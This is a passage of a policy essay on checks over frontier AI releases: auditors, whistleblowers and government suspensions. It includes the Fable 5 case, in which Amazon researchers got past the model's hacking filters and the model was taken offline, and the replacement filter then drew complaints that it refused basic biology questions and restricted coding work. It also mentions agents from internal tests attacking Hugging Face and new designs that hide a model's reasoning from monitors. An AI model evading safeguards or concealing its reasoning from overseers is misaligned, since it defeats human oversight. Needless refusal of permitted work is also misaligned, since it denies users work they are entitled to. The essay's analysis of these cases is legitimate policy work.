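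Unlike frontier safety, bias in hiring tools has an accepted measurement. The auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not forbid employers from using a tool that scores lower.

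Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers could not tell which, and called the result "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have been more likely to decide that the law did not apply to them.

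The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. When the comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

A law on frontier developers can avoid some of this by basing its scope on facts that companies have less room to interpret. Illinois uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California. From 2027, it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A company on that list would find it hard to explain a missing audit.

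### Who would choose the auditor under the new laws

The table compares Illinois' law, two California bills introduced in 2025, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The California entries describe the bills as their sponsors first framed them.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who sees the result | Effect of a bad result on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
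| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which also pays | Whether the developer meets its disclosure duties and follows its own safety framework | The public and the state, with redactions | None directly, but the attorney general can sue over a breach |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from private bodies approved by the state | Whether the developer meets the approved body's safety standards | The approved body, which reports to the state | The developer loses or fails to get legal protection, but can still release |
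| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | Whatever the client asks for | The audited company | None |
| White House Accord | The developer | Whether its controls and monitoring work | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should make sure that the company fixes the problem |

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the independent audit as the main difference between this law and those of California and New York. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described SB 315 as the only American AI law to require an outside audit, apparently leaving aside city rules like New York City's. This implies that neither of the California bills had become law by then.

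The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An auditor must report whether the developer substantially did so and describe any material deviation. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can insist that the auditor read this material on the premises and take no copies.

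The developer has to publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. As in California, the developer has to justify any redactions, and the permitted grounds are mainly trade secrets and security. These grounds are much narrower than OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", and it would be hard to use them to redact an embarrassing conclusion. The law gives the state access to the redacted report only, so the attorney general may start out knowing little more than the public.

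The law only partly addresses the conflict of interest. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can drop an auditor after one bad report and hire another the next year, which is the temptation in the earlier example. Auditors also don't need a licence. They must demonstrate competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although AI safety has few standards that everyone accepts. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist, and they note that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

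An annual audit will mostly come too late to affect a particular launch. A developer that releases a major model roughly every 110 days will release about three between audits. A bad report can't block the next release, but the attorney general could use it as evidence in a lawsuit, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties, and an audit at AAL-2 might cost more than the first fine. A developer that cared only about money and expected nothing worse than one fine could reasonably skip the first audit, though doing so would look very bad.

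California's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a defence if someone sued it over injury or property damage. This incentive gives audits some leverage without banning uncertified models, but it could also backfire. The developer from the decision rule holds a model back at a 6% chance of an accident, because its expected loss of $120 million exceeds its gain. If certification halves its share of the loss, the expected loss falls to $60 million and it releases the model. That is a good outcome only if the certifier was right to approve the company, so legal protection makes a careless or compliant auditor more dangerous.

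AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. It would create a public register of auditors, set rules on their independence, and give people a way to report misconduct. The bill wouldn't affect a release on its own, but it could help create the auditing profession that Illinois' law relies on.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Because of the words "or evaluator", a company could hire a tester who measures its model but doesn't judge the company's conduct. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord doesn't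 create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Two members of Congress from different parties have circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee private verification organisations, which large developers would hire to audit them. An auditor could then lose its licence as well as its client, which is an improvement on Illinois's approach, but the developer would still choose the auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

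Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a public alternative in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, and developers that refused to take part could not deploy their models. Because the bill requires only participation, a developer whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress later added a rule against that.

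### Public and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Governments tended to be more involved where failures could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where audits are numerous and a typical failure does less damage.

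By these criteria, frontier AI looks more like nuclear power than like accounting. A few companies control it, and the evidence includes methods of attack that nobody should publish. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in critical-risk tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave management checks, security checks and simpler black-box tests to private auditors under public supervision. Their study shows who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, so an industry could have kept the wrong arrangement for decades.

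Brundage and colleagues prefer audits done mostly by private organizations under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that letting one institution both write the rules and carry out the inspections would give it too much power. Under their proposal, governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, and punish negligent ones. They also suggest a body to inspect the auditors, like the one set up for American accountants after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

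Staffing is a serious objection to public auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff, with up to a dozen people investigating a single threat. If five developers each needed a team of 12 for each of four kinds of risk, that would take 240 people. Their estimate assumes an American industry with $25 billion in revenue, so a larger one would probably need more. But private audit firms would need the same specialists, and a developer can usually outbid both those firms and public auditors.

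Public auditors may also face pressure from their own government. IANS reports that at the signing of the accord, President Trump described AI as a race with one winner and one loser. An official whose superiors see a delay as a national defeat may find it as hard to deliver bad news as an auditor who fears losing a client. Public auditors don't depend on developers for work, but they also need a secure budget, a fixed term of office and the right to publish.

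Gujarat's experiment suggests a compromise in which auditors stay private but the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Its auditors were private before and after the reform, and they became much more honest once the plants lost that control. Stein and colleagues include publicly appointed private auditors among their four types. They expect these auditors to compete on quality to be reappointed, whereas auditors selected by the client compete partly on leniency. Brundage and colleagues similarly require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3, but the developer could still pay the auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels they considered practical in the near term.

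## Employees who warn the public or outside evaluators

Auditors and embedded evaluators can ask only for records they know or suspect exist, and employees can tell them what to ask for. Staff see unreleased models, failed tests and internal disagreements while a release is still undecided, so they often have the evidence and time that outside critics lack.

### What employees can add

In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Safety researchers read this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, to find out why a model misbehaves, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Critics who could study only released models had no way of knowing that the next ones might show less of their reasoning.

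Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised the conversation.

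Employees can also supply facts that a developer's account leaves out. If a system card states that a committee reviewed a worrying test result, someone who attended the meeting may know that the committee had ten minutes to read it. But an employee may see only one team's work, misunderstand another's, or have a grudge. An evaluator inside the company can check such a claim against the records, which a journalist usually can't do. Evaluators are therefore good people to warn, but the law does little to protect employees who talk to them.

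### Five routes and their risks

California's SB 53 gives some employees specific protection. The table shows how far it covers each way of raising a concern.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main risk to the employee | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Reaches people who can change the release | Managers ignore it or hold it against the employee | Yes, for some staff and some dangers |
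| Authorised contact with evaluators | Directs them to the right evidence | The company decides that the employee said too much | None specifically for talking to a private evaluator |
| Report to a regulator | Can start an investigation | The company identifies the source and retaliates | Yes, for the same staff and dangers |
| Resignation | Draws attention and costs the company expertise | Lost pay, shares and access | None for the lost pay |
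| Public statement | Reaches customers, investors and legislators | Dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidential information | None specifically for telling the public |

SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who comes across a danger may not qualify. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports.

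Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must brief their directors on the reports at least every quarter. A warning that just misses a briefing could take three months to reach the directors this way, nearly as long as the usual gap between major releases.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal,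 the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Agreements that keep former staff quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal a company's private information, while a non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company backed down after media coverage, and that the law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

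In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism of risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

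SB 53 has since turned part of this into law, including the anonymous internal channel and the protection for reports to government. It doesn't protect employees who report to an independent organisation such as METR. Companies would have good reason to resist a general right to publish confidential information, because an employee might misjudge a danger and expose a method of attack or a trade secret. Reporting to an independent organisation bound to secrecy would avoid much of that problem.

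### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal law already uses this standard, but only for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body, and conclude it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. Protection under SB 53 would be open to dispute because the employee would have to connect the danger to a catastrophic risk, which that law defines narrowly.

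Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, staff could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, but private evaluators are not on the list. Victims of retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they would have six years to file a claim but could not earn a reward like those American financial regulators offer. Double pay might not reassure an employee who could lose $2 million in shares.

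The bill has broad support but had not become law by early December 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites a letter of support from 22 groups. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill on 1 December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the final version omits the protections, supporters will have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

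### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating a leak. Its security staff asked Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. OpenAI dismissed all three employees on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

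Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the breach, which Greenblatt helped carry out. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

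Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations had happened more than once and not only in the researchers' work with outside evaluators. The company also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company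 had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Outsiders therefore can't establish whether any of the three researchers leaked anything, or whether their advocacy influenced the decision to fire them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Signal has presumably deleted some of the messages that might have settled the matter, so neither side can use them as evidence. Korbak calls the auto-delete setting a basic security practice.

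Thezvi accepts that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself, but thinks its record justifies scepticism. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. The 2026 case resembles his, which is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence but doesn't show what happened in 2026.

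On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

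### Why justified dismissals can still discourage contact

Other employees have to decide what to tell evaluators without knowing what their former colleagues did. An employee might believe OpenAI's account is probably true and still think there is a 30% chance that it fired people for conversations like hers. If she speaks up, she risks her career, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Even if every dismissal was deserved, employees who aren't told which rule was broken have little idea how to avoid breaking it, so they may also avoid conversations the company would have allowed.

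A small drop in each person's willingness to talk can leave evaluators much less likely to hear about a problem. If 20 employees know of a flaw and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 33%. If only three people know, it falls from 27% to 6%. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but frightened colleagues often influence one another.

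The evidence that fear has kept OpenAI staff from talking to outsiders is weak. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties, but he is a party to the dispute and his sources are anonymous. OpenAI said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Evaluators can't easily tell whether staff are withholding concerns, because an employee who has none may give the same answer as one who is too frightened to report them.

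Clear rules would help even if nobody settles the dispute. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in an October agreement with METR, said its employees should share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule without guessing, though it would still have excluded some of the technical details behind Balesni's concern. Under OpenAI's November terms, by contrast, a worried employee who isn't on the approved list can't approach Apollo privately.

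### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, one of the signatories, described it as a petition to the US government. She counted 1,386 names and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers.

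The signatories were harder to dismiss as uninformed than the celebrities and academics who had signed earlier appeals. Within two months, their employers' leaders had adopted the idea. METR's report on the breach shocked Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, who resigned days later and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. After his resignation drew wide attention, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed pacing. This sequence suggests that outside evaluators can influence a company's leaders through its employees, although the breach had already given those leaders good reason to worry.

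No company is known to have delayed or changed a particular release because of the letter. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, weeks after the letter was published. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but said it did so because the model failed to meet its safety standards. The executives' most concrete promise in September was to let evaluators into their offices, which a company can do without slowing down. The signatories had asked for a coordinated slowdown, so it is unsurprising that the letter had no immediate effect on any one company's releases.

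### Staff leverage and the cost of leaving

A developer can replace a lost customer more easily than a researcher who understands its training systems and might join a rival. OpenAI's employees used this leverage in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. About 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, many threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

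OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in order to restore a chief executive, but nobody has organised anything comparable over the safety of a release. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and two other staff members concerned about safety appeared not to have signed the employees' letter. Perhaps a tenth of the industry's workforce supported "Pacing the Frontier", and its signatories addressed the government instead of threatening to leave their employers.

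Under the earlier decision rule, the developer would hold back its model if outsiders or staff could add more than $80 million to the cost of releasing it. If each resignation costs $2 million in recruitment and lost work, 41 employees can stop the launch by threatening to leave together. If 40 of them instead resign in groups of ten over four launches, each group costs the company only $20 million, so every launch goes ahead.

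Departures can also remove the people inside a company who are most likely to object to its next release. By May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their safety concerns had recently left, including Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also closed the team he had led with Ilya Sutskever, which worked on controlling more capable future systems. Those who resigned may have tried everything else first, and staying would not necessarily have changed any release.

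Some former employees gain influence elsewhere. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and colleagues who left around the same time founded Anthropic. But former staff's advantage over other outsiders as critics of their old employer shrinks over time. With about 110 days between major releases, a researcher who left a year ago may never have seen the last three models.

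## Governments and courts that can stop a release

An employee or tester who can't persuade a developer may still persuade an official with power over it. The official has to think about everyone a model might harm, while the developer in the earlier decision rule counts only its own losses. A critic therefore usually needs much less evidence to worry the official than to worry the developer.

### Who has to prove what

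In September 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor who had seen nerve damage in a few patients taking the drug. Kelsey asked the company to show that the drug was safe despite this, and it never satisfied her. By the end of the year, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

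Florence had no access to the company's records and had noticed nerve damage, a lesser harm than the birth defects thalidomide also caused. The letter still mattered because American law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so an unanswered doubt was enough to keep the drug off general sale. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, a few cases of nerve damage would probably not have been enough.

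A medicine can pass review before sale and still prove dangerous. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 with the FDA's approval, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. So medicines regulators also need powers to intervene after approval, when they usually have to make the case against the product themselves.

The table compares approval of medicines with three ways in which governments have tried to control AI models.

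| Approach | Who has to show what | What happens while the question is open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of medicines in the US | The company must show that the medicine is safe and effective for its intended use | The medicine stays off the market |
| EU's AI Act | The developer must document how it manages severe risks, and the European Commission must justify any restriction | The model normally stays on sale |
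| US export controls on Claude Fable 5 | Officials relied on their own assessment, and the developer then had to satisfy them | The model went offline |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | The state must prove its claims in court | The company carries on unless a judge issues an interim order |

Requiring approval before release places the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence. If officials have to prove the danger instead, a developer can benefit from keeping poor records or running few tests. Prior approval is also the only useful kind of control over a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because no later order can recall the copies.

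Approval before release, which the FDA requires for new drugs, would be harder to apply to AI models. Drug trials measure agreed outcomes in patients with a particular illness, and the pill stays the same after approval. AI developers have no accepted way to show that a general-purpose model is safe, and they may change its filters every week. The FDA's standard review also takes about ten months. If AI reviews took as long, a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would have two more ready before it could sell the first.

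### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. It gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for weeks to look for ways around Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source said only that officials had known about the launch and had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

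Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

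On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff in the United States, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

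Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work.

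### How serious the finding was

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing dangerous. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the test.

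Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though some of them may not have read the report.

The government was concerned about a different risk. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done this analysis,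 he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, because a strong safeguard may still be too weak for an exceptionally capable model, and the government may know things about foreign intelligence services that Anthropic doesn't. But Lutnick's order gave no specifics about the concern, so Anthropic could not answer it directly.

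A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios another explanation, saying Anthropic had brought the suspension on itself by dismissing the finding as isolated. If the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, the source said, "this would have never happened".

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those conversations. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading model's hacking abilities, so he may not have wanted action against this one. Amazon's warning was more believable because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, so its interests were mixed.

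Amazon's finding led to a model's removal from the market in about a day, even though experts disputed the finding's importance. OpenAI is not known to have changed the launch of GPT-6 Astra because of AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks. The severity of the two findings can't explain the difference. Jassy could speak directly to a cabinet member, and the administration was ready to act within hours.

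The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The conflict doesn't show that officials acted in bad faith over Fable, and later in June they also asked OpenAI to delay a launch. But critics who take a finding to an official with broad discretion lose control over what happens to it.

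### Wrongful suspension and wrongful release

When a finding is disputed, officials can err by suspending a model that was safe enough or by leaving a dangerous one on sale.

Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its customers $30 million a day and a repair takes 18 days, about as long as Fable was offline. The suspension then costs $540 million. Suppose also that, if the finding is serious, attackers will use the model to do $1 billion of damage a day, or $18 billion over the same period. Officials should then suspend the model if they think there is more than a 3% chance that the finding is serious.

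Anthropic's claim about weaker models, if true, would change this answer. If attackers could do 95% of the same damage with other models, suspending Fable would prevent only $900 million of the $18 billion. Officials should then act only if they think the finding is more than 60% likely to be serious. They therefore needed to know what Fable added to the tools attackers already had, as well as whether someone could get past its filters.

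It also matters how quickly officials can check. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the finding is serious, other models can't do the same damage, and a review can settle the matter in three days. They have three cautious options:

- Suspending the model for the full 18 days costs $540 million.
- Leaving it on sale during the review, and suspending it for 18 days only if the finding is serious, costs an expected $354 million.
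- Suspending it during the review, and restoring it after three days if the finding is minor, costs an expected $135 million.

With these invented figures, officials should suspend first but review the finding quickly. If Anthropic was right about the finding, the Fable order may have been a reasonable precaution on 12 June and a mistake a week later. Anthropic had checked by the first evening that another company's public model could do the same thing, but nobody had set a deadline for the government to confirm or reject that result.

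Critics of medicines regulators have long complained that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients a delayed drug would have helped. The effects of the Fable suspension were more visible because customers lost a product they were already using. If the government had quietly blocked the model before launch, few people would have known what they were missing, and there might have been less pressure to resolve the dispute.

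### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks.

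Participation under the order is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. It is therefore much weaker on paper than medicines approval, but developers still have to consider what might happen if they refuse. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

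Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that in late June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model to a small group of vetted partners. The company released it more widely in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step does so alone.

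When Fable returned, Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to help test them. It also agreed to notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards, share its new defences for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Thomas and colleagues.

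Government testers can therefore expect earlier and better access, backed by a threat that OpenAI's embedded assessors don't have. Other critics gain much less, because they can't see the classified benchmarks or the administration's testing framework. The administration completed the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An academic who finds a flaw can report it to CAISI, but has no published standard to cite when arguing that the flaw should delay a launch.

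The government's legal power to stop a release is also uncertain. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules generally don't cover customers who use a model remotely, because the company never sends them the model. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with constitutional protection for published code. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling, so the government got the suspension without having to defend its legal argument.

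On the night of the suspension, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling every model with a narrow weakness like Fable's would halt nearly all new releases. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and said that no such review was required. Members of Congress from both parties questioned this way of making policy.

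### The European Union's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't need permission to put a general-purpose model on the European market. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties under the Act, and its AI Office can investigate models already on the market.

The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a severe risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious and well-supported risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's courts.

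The act also gives some outsiders a formal way to start this process. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, so it can raise a concern before it has all the evidence. Businesses that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer. Campaign groups and journalists have no such right, but they can send what they find to the office or the panel.

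In early December 2026 these powers were only four months old. The number of recalls would be a poor guide to their effect, because the AI Office can hold talks with a developer before it requests any measures, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. A developer might change a model after such talks, as xAI did with the Grok app after talking to Ofcom, and critics might never learn that the AI Office had asked for the change.

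The powers are much harder to apply to a model used only inside a company, because most of the duties cover models that a developer puts on the European market. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company with European customers, came from internal tests in the United States. A developer can also launch elsewhere first and in Europe later, which would protect Europeans from some risks but not from an attack by a model running abroad.

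### California's lawsuit

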